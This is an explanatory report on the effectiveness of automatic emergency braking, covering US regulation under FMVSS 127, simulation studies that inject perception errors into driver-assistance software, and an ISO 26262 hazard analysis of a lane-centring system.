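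The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent (one run). The table shows the average percentage by which AEB reduced the 25 mph test speed with low beams on. Each cell lists the results at 0, 10 and 20 lux. The table's figures come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
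|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0, 9, 39% | 0, 95, 62% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30, 31, 84% | 38, 33, 32% | 53, 58, 62% | 0, 0, 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100, 100, 100% | 100, 100, 100% | 100, 100, 100% | 100, 82, 100% |

Reflective strips help human drivers because the moving pattern of limbs looks like a person walking, but they hindered the Honda and the Mazda. Neither car slowed at all for the dummy with the strips, although the Mazda had slowed for the same dummy in plain black at every light level.

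Darkness alone cannot explain these results. More light helped when the dummy wore black, but when it wore white, the Honda did worse at 20 lux than at 10. Kidd and Spivey conclude that either the sensors are insufficient or the detection software is too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. The software seems the more likely cause, because the strips made the dummy brighter without making it easier to detect. A neural network trained mostly on ordinary clothes may not recognize a few bright bars moving in the dark as a person.

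The Forester's success is harder to interpret. Its EyeSight system has two cameras and can measure the distance to an upright object by comparing their images, without first recognising what the object is. That could make it less sensitive to clothing, but an experiment with three cars cannot distinguish this effect from better training or a lower braking threshold.

The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in IIHS's night test. A good result with a dummy in one set of clothes is therefore weak evidence of how a car will perform with the dummy in another. This also applies to the redesigned CX-5, which now earns a good pedestrian rating, because IIHS bases that rating on tests with the standard dummy.

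AAA, the US motoring organisation, ran a similar test in 2025 with four cars at 25 mph. The cars avoided the dummy at night in 60 percent of runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others, so the problem is not limited to the Honda and the Mazda. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) describes the remaining 40 percent as failures to detect the dummy, but in some of those runs the car may have detected it and braked too late. Avoidance has improved since 2019, but four cars are too small a sample of the market to show precisely by how much.

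### What FMVSS 127 requires

Poor ratings do not keep a system off the market. The only minimum standard for AEB in US cars so far has been a voluntary pledge that 20 manufacturers made in 2016. To meet it, AEB only has to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, and meet some requirements on warnings. The manufacturers have now met the pledge in full, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

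Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) sets a much higher minimum. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires AEB, pedestrian AEB and FCW on new cars and light trucks. In the track tests, the car must not touch the target. Contact at 2 mph is therefore a failure, whereas IIHS would still award points for the reduction in speed.

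| Test | Light | Highest test speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, or car moving at 12 mph | Day | 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
| Car ahead brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | Day | 50 mph |
| Adult crosses from the right | Day and dark | 37 mph |
| Adult runs across from the left | Day | 37 mph |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | Day | 31 mph |
| Adult stands in the lane | Day and dark | 34 mph |
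| Adult walks along the lane | Day and dark | 40 mph |

In the tests between 50 and 62 mph, the tester brakes about a second after the warning, but only at roughly 0.4 g, and AEB has to supply the rest of the braking. This represents a driver who reacts but brakes too gently. Neither Ford driver braked at all, and when the driver doesn't brake, the tests require a complete stop only from speeds up to 50 mph.

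The standard also requires AEB to work outside the test speeds, up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and about 45 mph for pedestrians. Above 62 mph, however, it does not specify how much speed the car must lose, as the NTSB points out. A car at 75 mph that began to brake fully 0.3 seconds before impact would have activated its AEB and still hit the obstacle at about 70 mph. The NTSB therefore called the benefit for a crash like the one in San Antonio speculative. A system that can stop a car from 50 or 62 mph will probably cut its speed by far more than 5 mph, because the same sensors and software work at 75 mph.

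Two further tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In either test, AEB may not add more than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) of braking.

The tests are a weak check on false braking in traffic. A system that wrongly brakes for 1 in 1,000 harmless objects, which can mean a false stop every hour, would pass all 20 test runs 98 percent of the time. A few track runs can expose a system that always brakes for steel plates, but only long road trials or data from customers' cars can measure rare errors. Neither test includes an overpass or a shadow, which feature in the complaints against Honda and Tesla.

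The missed-object tests have a similar gap, since the standard has no test with reflective clothing, a motorcycle or a cut-out. A system tuned only to the standard could still fail in all three cases.

### The proposed delay to 2031

In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian, clarified the rules for warnings and denied the other changes that petitioners had requested. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, wrote that the litigation and the Trump administration's freeze on regulation had left carmakers in limbo.

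On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the compliance date for major manufacturers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the delay with preliminary NCAP tests of 2025 models, in which AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". When NHTSA proposed the standard in 2023, it cited its own 2020 research as evidence that higher-speed tests were practicable.

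The IIHS results are consistent with the agency's account, because a car that stops from 43 mph in 23 metres needs 31 metres at 50 mph, and the IIHS vehicle test leaves out pedestrians in the dark, where the clothing experiment found the largest failures. But the results also show how fast manufacturers can improve their systems to pass a test, which weakens the case that three more years would not be enough. NHTSA's announcement gives no pass rates, so it does not show whether most 2025 models narrowly failed a few runs or were far from compliance.

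Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argues that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes systems that slow a car by only 10 mph from 25 mph. The group also finds it inconsistent for the government to delay the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. But robotaxis usually carry far more sensors than an ordinary car, so they are a poor guide to what a cheap car can do by 2029.

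The strongest objection to a two-year delay is that more people would die. The group cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard will save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year. That estimate applies once compliant cars have replaced all others, so a two-year delay would lose up to two years' worth of the benefit, spread over the decades in which cars from those two model years stay on the road. The loss would be smaller if many manufacturers met the standard early.

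The requirements may change as well as the date. NHTSA is also asking for data on whether they are practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking, and is allowing 60 days for comments. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants the requirements left as they are.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

Even the weaker systems already on the road prevent about half of the crashes they address. The largest estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which US regulators and carmakers pool their data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. Nine manufacturers, not including Tesla, supplied data.

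Since the police reports do not record how far each car had driven, PARTS compared two kinds of crash. Let A be the number of cars with AEB that hit the vehicle in front, and B the number with AEB that were in control crashes, a type on which AEB should have no influence. C and D are the same counts for cars without AEB. The estimated reduction is

E = 1 − (A/B) / (C/D).

If cars without AEB had 1,000 rear-end crashes for every 1,000 control crashes and cars with AEB had 510, E would be 49 percent. The control crashes are a proxy for how much and where people drive.

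| Crash type and function | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, AEB | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (with injury) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Leaving the road, lane departure warning and lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% | Not significant |
| Leaving the road, the same plus lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

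AEB prevents a larger share of injury crashes than of all crashes, partly because it also makes crashes milder. A collision at 15 mph instead of 35 is still a crash, but it often injures no one. The share is lower for fatal and serious crashes than for injury crashes overall. PARTS attributes this in part to high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances that AEB is not designed for.

Newer systems prevent more rear-end crashes, with the reduction rising from 45.5 percent for models from 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for models from 2021 to 2023. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS) reports that a separate method based on the mileage of individual vehicles gave a reduction of 50 percent, close to the 48 percent from crash counts. This agreement matters more than the narrow statistical margin of the main estimate because it makes it less likely that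 the choice of control crashes distorted the result. PARTS could not tell whether AEB was on at the time of a crash, so the effect of a working system may be somewhat larger.

Estimates for pedestrians vary more. Earlier IIHS research found 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with pedestrian AEB, three times the PARTS figure. PARTS also counts cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom older systems often could not recognise, which may explain part of the gap. The IIHS figure is an average, and the effect on dark roads was negligible. According to AASHTO Journal, more than 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen after dark. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports that the same IIHS research found a reduction of 32 percent on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, 34 percent at 30 to 35 mph, and no reduction at 50 mph or more.

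AEB can be highly effective on average and still fail almost completely in particular situations, because the average counts all crashes equally and most crashes are minor. Among the cars without AEB in the PARTS data, only 4,680 of 467,498 rear-end crashes, or 1 percent, were fatal or serious. If AEB had prevented none of these, the overall reduction would have dropped only from 49.1 to about 48.7 percent. A carmaker's AEB could therefore be useless against stopped cars at highway speed without visibly changing the overall reduction.

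As AEB prevents rear-end crashes, the kinds it cannot prevent become a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 2 in 100 rear-end crashes are of a kind that AEB never prevents. If AEB cuts the total to 51, those 2 become about 4 percent of the remaining crashes. Investigators who look only at crashes of cars with AEB will therefore find such crashes over-represented, and cannot infer from them that AEB rarely works. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) uses this shift to look for weaknesses. It compares the share of crashed cars that have a given function across different drivers, roads, light and weather. Where that share is unusually high, the function is probably preventing fewer crashes, although other differences between drivers can produce the same pattern.

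## Simulations that inject perception errors into driving functions

Engineers on a test track control what is in front of the car but not how its software perceives it. When the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in Kidd and Spivey's experiment, outsiders could not tell whether the software had missed the dummy, detected it too late or placed it outside the car's path. In a simulator, researchers can introduce a specific perception error, such as deleting the vehicle ahead for half a second, and see whether the car crashes when ACC or AEB acts on the altered data.

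The simulator stores the true position and speed of every road user. Researchers first run a scenario without an added error, then repeat it with one chosen error in the data that reaches the driving function. The simulation has to run as a closed loop, in which the car's braking and steering change its position and the simulator generates the next perception data from that new position. Because traffic and sensor noise vary at random, researchers repeat each version many times and compare the collision rates.

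### The perceived world as the true world plus an error

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, call the component that alters the picture a perception error model. If W is the true state of the surrounding road users and E is the error, the model's output is

PEM(W) = W + E,

and the driving function responds to W + E instead of W. The model thus stands in for the sensors and the perception software together. Simulating the sensors themselves takes far more computing power, since a simulated camera has to produce images at the resolution and rate of the real one. Networks trained on synthetic images also transfer poorly to real ones.

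Most experiments concentrate on two kinds of error. Measurement noise scatters an object's position or speed around the true value, usually with a bell-curve distribution centred on zero, so a tracker can average much of it out. A misdetection removes the object altogether. Researchers often model misdetections with a Markov chain, which switches at random between two states, "detected" and "missed". Let a be the rate per second at which the software loses a detected object and b the rate at which it finds a missed one again. The average miss then lasts 1/b seconds and the average detection 1/a seconds, so the share of time in which the object is missing is

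(1/b) / (1/a + 1/b) = a / (a + b).

The share of time a detector misses a vehicle doesn't measure how long each miss lasts. A detector that misses a vehicle 10 percent of the time may lose it for a tenth of a second every second, or for two seconds every twenty. Both patterns get the same accuracy score, but a car closing on a stopped vehicle can easily avoid a crash with the first and may not be able to with the second.

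### A lead vehicle that vanishes for 0.4 seconds

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a December 2025 study, simulated highway driving in which the car's perception system stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The car crashed in 27.3 percent of these runs, but never in the same scenario without the error.

The simulated car had a lidar, a neural network that detected objects in the lidar data, and a tracker that linked detections by position and overlap. Two simple controllers received the tracked objects. AEB braked when TTC fell below 1.2 seconds, and ACC kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead. The six scenarios were highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins, a parked vehicle partly blocking the lane, bends, and traffic with several vehicles. Each ran 120 times without injected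 errors, for a total of 720 baseline runs. The researchers altered the detected objects, as in a perception error model, and left the lidar data unchanged.

Losing the lead vehicle delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and the minimum TTC fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The critical step came when the vehicle reappeared and the software treated it as a new object, as Uber's software did with the pedestrian in Tempe. AEB then had no closing speed from which to compute a TTC, although the vehicle was already dangerously close. The system therefore loses the time the miss lasts plus the time needed to re-estimate the closing speed.

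A tracker that kept the old track would have done much better. Suppose the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as it disappears, and the tracker assumes its speed stays constant. After 0.4 seconds, the estimated position is off by ½ × 6 × 0.4² = 0.48 metres and the estimated speed by 2.4 m/s, which is still usable for braking. After 2 seconds, the errors are 12 metres and 12 m/s, and the old track is as misleading as the prediction that made the Cruise robotaxi hit the bus.

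Every tracker must eventually drop an object that is no longer detected. *The missing link* (2021) and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) use the same worked example, in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Two separate groups of nine misses are harmless, because the tracker bridges each group.

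In the error-free runs, emergency braking peaked at no more than 6 m/s². The last moment to brake is at a TTC of v/2a, so braking at 6 m/s² from a TTC of 1.2 seconds can prevent a collision at closing speeds up to 2 × 6 × 1.2 = 14.4 m/s (32 mph). If braking starts 0.6 seconds later, that limit is halved, and a car closing at 32 mph still hits the vehicle ahead at about 23 mph.

The comparison between runs with and without the error is more reliable than either percentage alone. The paper gives no vehicle speeds, so the 27.3 percent cannot be applied to other traffic. It also reports a minimum TTC of 1.6 seconds across all the error-free runs, yet AEB with a threshold of 1.2 seconds acted in 6.1 percent of them. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, but the software may have underestimated TTC.

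The same experiment tested other errors.

| Injected error | Result |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle missing, stop-and-go traffic | Gap below 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, against 2.3% without the error |
| Phantom vehicle, highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20%, highway | Braking 0.5 s late; TTC below 1 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Detection flickering between frames | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

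In almost three quarters of the runs with a false emergency stop, the phantom obstacle that triggered it had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. In the runs with a vanishing vehicle, slowing the car whenever its detections became unstable reduced highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of runs but lengthened trips by 6.8 percent.

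Waiting for consecutive frames can delay or prevent emergency braking, especially when another vehicle crosses the car's path. The emergency braking method in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), which uses such a rule, braked in 99.95 percent of avoidable collisions with a braking vehicle ahead, but in only 75.8 percent of those with a crossing vehicle. When it did brake for a crossing vehicle, it braked an average of 0.35 seconds before impact. A vehicle ahead stays in the car's path long enough to pass the test, while a crossing vehicle may enter the path and be hit within a few frames.

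### How long against how often

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected the Apollo driving software to a simulator and replaced its perception with error models. The car had to approach a vehicle, follow it and stop behind it at a red light. Raising the detection rate made success more likely only up to about 75 percent of frames. The length of the longest uninterrupted miss had a much stronger influence. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

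Their second scenario, a pedestrian crossing the road, limits this finding. Noise of up to 12 percent in the pedestrian's distance and 1.5 degrees in direction hardly affected safety. However, when the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but kept losing the track, safety fell as the losses became more frequent. When it lost the track in nearly half of the frames, it had no estimate of the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake, as in the Tempe crash. The car can brake for a vehicle ahead based on position alone, because that vehicle is already in its path, but to brake for a pedestrian at the kerb it must also detect movement. The error rate the car can tolerate therefore depends on which quantity the error removes, such as position or speed.

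Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, tested ACC with misdetections and noise together. They varied how often misses began but kept the average miss at 0.25 seconds. When misses began at a rate of 0.5 per second, the distance to the vehicle ahead was missing 11 percent of the time, and all four controllers kept following the vehicle. At a rate of 3 per second, the distance was missing 43 percent of the time, and the three ordinary controllers failed, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

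Frequent misses also produce more long ones, so this result may not mean that the number of errors matters more than their length. At these rates, a miss of more than 0.4 seconds occurs about every 11 seconds in the first case and every 3 seconds in the second. The results also agree with the plateau at 75 percent, since the software detected the vehicle 89 percent of the time in the first case and 57 percent in the second.

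The fourth controller remained stable because it changed its rule when a detection was missed. When the vehicle ahead was detected, it braked by 2.61 m/s² for each metre the gap was too short, plus 1.76 m/s² for each m/s of excess speed. It braked only for excess speed, by 2.52 m/s² for each m/s, when the distance was missing, so the car matched the speed of the vehicle ahead until the distance was available again.

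Yan and colleagues also derived a condition under which the average squared error stays bounded. Applied to a single quantity whose error grows as e^(gt) during a miss, it requires

b > 2g,

so the average miss must be shorter than 1/(2g), however rarely misses occur. If g is 1 per second, that limit is half a second. Long misses are rare, but the error grows so fast during them that they dominate the average.

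The controller's success depends on the generous assumptions that it always detects when the distance is missing and still receives the relative speed. Neither was true of the Ford in Philadelphia while its log showed no vehicle. The method also assumes known error rates and, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out constant biases.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on a different driving task, in which a car has to find a gap in traffic at an intersection without signals. About half of the 18,356 simulations included an injected error. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and phantom vehicles by 2.2. Most runs still ended safely, because the odds without an injected error were only about 1 in 100. Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, and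 intermittent ones by 2.3. Delaying the car's perception by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

Which vehicle the error concerned mattered even more. An error about the first crossing vehicle, whether a miss or a phantom, raised the odds sixfold. The same errors about the third vehicle cut the odds to a quarter of the baseline, probably because they made the car choose a different, safer gap. Averaging over all missed vehicles would hide this difference. The result applies to ACC and AEB only in general terms, because neither chooses gaps in crossing traffic.

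ACC tolerates isolated errors in measured speed as well as isolated missed objects. In the simulations of *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), failures generally came from repeated false speed measurements, not from a single one.

### Which barriers stopped a wrong distance or a wrong curve

None of these experiments had a driver in the loop. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added a driver, AEB, and limits on how hard the system may accelerate or brake. It tested OpenPilot, which combines ACC and lane centring, in six scenarios where the car approaches slower traffic at 50 mph.

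For ACC, the injected error added 10 to 38 metres to the computed distance of the vehicle ahead, with the largest error at the shortest range. A vehicle 20 metres ahead and travelling 20 mph slower therefore appeared to be 58 metres away, which raised the computed time to collision from 2.2 to 6.5 seconds. For lane centring, the error changed the computed curvature of the road by 3 percent. Without barriers, every run with an injected error ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The table gives the share of these accidents that each barrier prevented.

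| Barrier | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB using the same wrong data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who responds after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB with independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The first column shows the value of a separate data source most clearly. When AEB used the same wrong distance as ACC, both failed, as ACC and lane centring did in the Mountain View Tesla. A real car would not match the perfect score for independent data, because the second source in the simulation contained no errors, whereas a real radar would have its own. The simulated AEB also braked very early. Its first stage began at a TTC equal to the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8, which is 5.9 seconds at 50 mph, and already used 90 percent of the braking force. A production car with this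 rule would often brake hard behind slower traffic.

AEB was less useful against curvature errors. It helped only when the car happened to be accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so that AEB stopped it before it left the lane. A quick driver was the most effective safeguard. Drivers who responded after 1 second prevented 78 percent of these accidents, and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent.

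With both errors present, adding AEB to the driver lowered the prevention rate from 69 percent to about 52 percent, because AEB had priority and its braking overrode the driver's steering. Safeguards can therefore interfere with each other in ways that separate tests would not reveal. The size of this effect depends on the simulated rules, since UNECE's rules and carmakers' designs resolve such conflicts differently.

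OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any injected error, 10 of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Some failures in the runs with injected errors may therefore have little to do with those errors.

### The same fault at a worse moment

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the timing of faults. The researchers corrupted two bits in the stored values of OpenPilot's neural network, a fault that cosmic radiation can cause in computer memory. Randomly chosen bits had almost no effect, so they used bits that strongly distorted the computed path. They then compared faults that began at random times with faults that began in risky situations, such as when the car was too close to the vehicle ahead and still closing in, or was near a lane line.

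| | Random time | Risky moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe following distance | 31% of runs | 42.25% |
| Lane departure | 68% | 76% |
| Forward collision | 21.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time until the first unsafe state | 6.5 s | 3.64 s |

Timing the faults clearly made dangerous states more common and brought them on sooner. Its effect on forward collisions is less certain, because the difference of 3 percentage points is only 12 collisions in 400 runs, which could be chance. But the "random" faults all began 20 to 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the comparison probably understates the effect of timing.

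Lane centring failed fastest. Faults that steered the car right caused a lane departure in every run, after an average of 1.32 seconds. Zhao and colleagues did not compare barriers, but a driver who has just looked back at the road would usually respond too late.

The effect of a fault depends on where it enters the software as well as when. *FaultGene* (2026) reports tests that corrupted values in perception, planning or control. Perception faults reduced the success rate least, and control faults reduced it most. Later stages can smooth out a perception error or keep working until it passes, but a wrong control command goes straight to the brakes or the steering.

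### Noise in the images of a driving model

A model that turns images directly into a driving path has no object list to alter, so researchers have to disturb its images instead. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *When and How Severely* with Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, which takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a short explanation. They applied noise, fog, darkening and brightening to 1,996 recorded driving clips and measured how far the planned path deviated from the one the car had driven.

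A level of image noise counted as safe if the average error rose by less than 15 percent. For lane keeping and following a vehicle, the limit was a standard deviation of 50, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For stop signals and intersections, it was at least 70, the strongest noise in the test. Holding a lane or a distance requires constant, precise measurement, while a traffic light stands out even in a noisy image. The ranking is tentative because the statistical uncertainty in the lane-keeping limit runs from 10 to 70.

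Large errors, however, were more common at stop signals than in lane keeping when the noise changed the model's explanation. Of these cases, 11.8 percent at stop signals fell into the two most severe of six groups, compared with 2.9 percent in lane keeping. Noise disturbs lane keeping early but moves the path only a little, while wrong decisions at stop signals are rarer and change the path a lot. A single noise limit for all driving would not account for this difference.

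The model never drove in this experiment, so the experiment included no crashes and no barriers. Each clip continued as recorded, so the results cannot show whether a small lane-keeping error would correct itself in the next image or grow until the car left the lane. Good results on recordings are also weak evidence of safe driving. *LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop tests with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in which two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89 and 93 percent of runs, respectively.

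### Real errors, real controllers and real drivers

Injection experiments introduce perception errors deliberately, so they can show how often a collision results when a vehicle disappears from the perception output for half a second. Recorded driving is needed to estimate how often such disappearances occur.

The pattern of errors is also partly invented. In the intermittent mode of Nascimento and colleagues, the software made a new random choice in every 14.5-millisecond cycle about whether to inject an error. Even with a 50 percent chance of a miss in each cycle, 28 misses in a row, about 0.4 seconds, would occur only once in some 270 million attempts. Real misses cluster because glare, fog or an unfamiliar shape persists from one image to the next. Simulated errors may therefore be much too mild even when they are frequent.

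Simulated perception errors can be learned from data. Piazzoni and colleagues compared Apollo's output with a public collection of recorded driving and built error models for camera, lidar and both together. Such models reproduce errors that are common in the recordings, but the recordings may include few cases such as a stopped car on a highway at night. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) instead ran Apollo's perception software in simulation. They varied the scenes until the software missed obstacles, then checked whether the car ended up in danger. The software itself produces these errors, although it does so on artificial images and lidar data.

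The simulated controllers are either simple textbook rules or open-source software. Ford, Tesla and Honda do not publish their trackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether their cars would treat a vehicle as new after 0.4 seconds without detecting it, after 2 seconds or not at all. The mechanism is general, but the timing comes from one simulated tracker. A manufacturer could run the same experiment on its own software in a few days, and a regulator could ask for the result.

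The drivers are the least realistic part of these simulations. Chen and colleagues' simulated drivers always responded correctly after a fixed time, while the Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia and the Tesla driver in Mountain View did nothing. The simulations also often leave out the road behind the car. The December 2025 study measured the danger of a rear-end collision after false braking only by the gap to the vehicle behind, which fell below 1.2 seconds after 38.7 percent of the false stops.

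## Hazard analysis step by step: the US study of a generic lane-centring system

Engineers designing a new system have to find the errors that matter before there is anything to simulate. They do this with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Carmakers rarely publish their analyses, but the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, carried out a public one for NHTSA in 2015 and 2016. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) analyses a generic system rather than a product on sale. It follows the concept phase of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. This phase comes before the detailed design of hardware and software.

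### System description and malfunctions

Becker and colleagues first describe the system and set its boundary. A control module keeps the car on a reference path, usually the middle of the lane, by requesting torque from the power steering. Switches, displays and driver-monitoring sensors connect the system to the driver. The researchers place the steering and brakes outside the boundary and assume both work. They also leave out perception errors that happen while the electronics are working properly, such as those in poor light.

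The first search method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Analysts list all the system's intended functions and apply the same guidewords to each. The table shows the results for one function, which calculates the torque that returns the car to its path.

| Guideword | Malfunction | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | No torque calculated | Too little |
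| More than intended | Torque too high | Too much |
| Less than intended | Torque too low | Too little |
| Intermittent | Torque calculated on and off | Too little or too much |
| Incorrect direction | Torque towards the wrong side | Too much |
| Not requested | Torque although the car is already on its path | Too much |
| Locked | Same torque wherever the car is | Too little or too much |

Applying the seven guidewords to the system's 24 functions produced 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. About half of the 113 are perception malfunctions, which affect how the system detects lane lines, road edges, signs and other vehicles, or how it locates the car in its lane. Perception has this large a share even though the study considers only electronic faults as causes.

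### Unsafe commands

The second method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a control problem and starts from the system's commands instead of its parts. Analysts first ask when giving or not giving each command would be dangerous, then look for causes.

Becker and colleagues examined six commands. The control module can shift the car sideways, switch the system on, or switch it off. The driver can press the switch to turn the system on or off, or take over the steering.

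The context for the sideways command depends on whether the shift leads towards the reference path or away from it, and on whether another system, such as stability control, is requesting a shift in the same direction, the opposite direction, both or neither. In each of the resulting eight contexts, the analysts considered nine possibilities, including that the module gives no command, gives one, gives it too late or makes it too strong. An algorithm merged these 72 cells into 11 statements, one of which is that the module commands a shift away from the middle of the lane. Across all six commands, the analysts identified 48 unsafe control actions.

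HAZOP and STPA led to almost the same hazards. STPA added the case in which neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the analysts merged with faulty handovers. They ended up with five vehicle-level hazards.

### Rating the risk

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is.
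- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

A table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. If no class is zero, adding the class numbers gives the same result, with 10 meaning D, 9 meaning C, 8 meaning B and 7 meaning A. Lower sums are labelled QM (quality management), which means the ordinary development process is enough.

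Suppose the system steers too little on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and the driver is not paying attention. The car could hit a rigid object beside the road (S3), the situation is very common (E4), and the driver can hardly prevent the crash (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. The analysts rated each hazard across 48 driving situations and kept the worst result.

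| Hazard | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | D |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 twice because drivers misuse such systems. They cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. Severity and exposure are the same in both ratings, so the drop from ASIL D to B comes from changing controllability from C3 to C1. The lower rating therefore depends entirely on the driver's ability to control the vehicle.

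Too much steering is rated D even with an engaged driver. One likely reason is that the study defines this hazard with no limit on the steering torque, so the driver might not be able to overpower the system. Real systems often limit the torque, to 3 newton-metres in the study's example, but even a weak torque can take a car out of its lane.

Each hazard then becomes a safety goal, such as preventing excessive steering that makes the car leave its lane, and the goal keeps the hazard's rating. The rating determines how much effort the manufacturer must put into design and testing. For an ASIL D goal, ISO 26262 recommends a target of less than one violation caused by random hardware faults per 100 million hours of operation. That target does not limit how often a working camera misreads a lane line.

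### From goals to causes and requirements

Becker and colleagues used two further analyses to look for causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, listing the ways each component can fail and tracing each failure to its effect on the car. With it, they found 53 failure modes and 211 possible faults in 13 subsystems. A full FMEA would also estimate how likely each cause is and how well the design detects it, but a generic system has no specific design to assess.

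The second step of STPA traces each of the 48 unsafe control actions back through the control loop. This gave 1,005 possible causes, of which 601 are external disturbances or interactions with other components, such as electromagnetic interference, moisture, vibration and heat. Only 12 are wrong, missing, inaccurate or delayed sensor measurements. That number is low because of the study's boundary, so it is not evidence that sensors rarely mislead lane centring.

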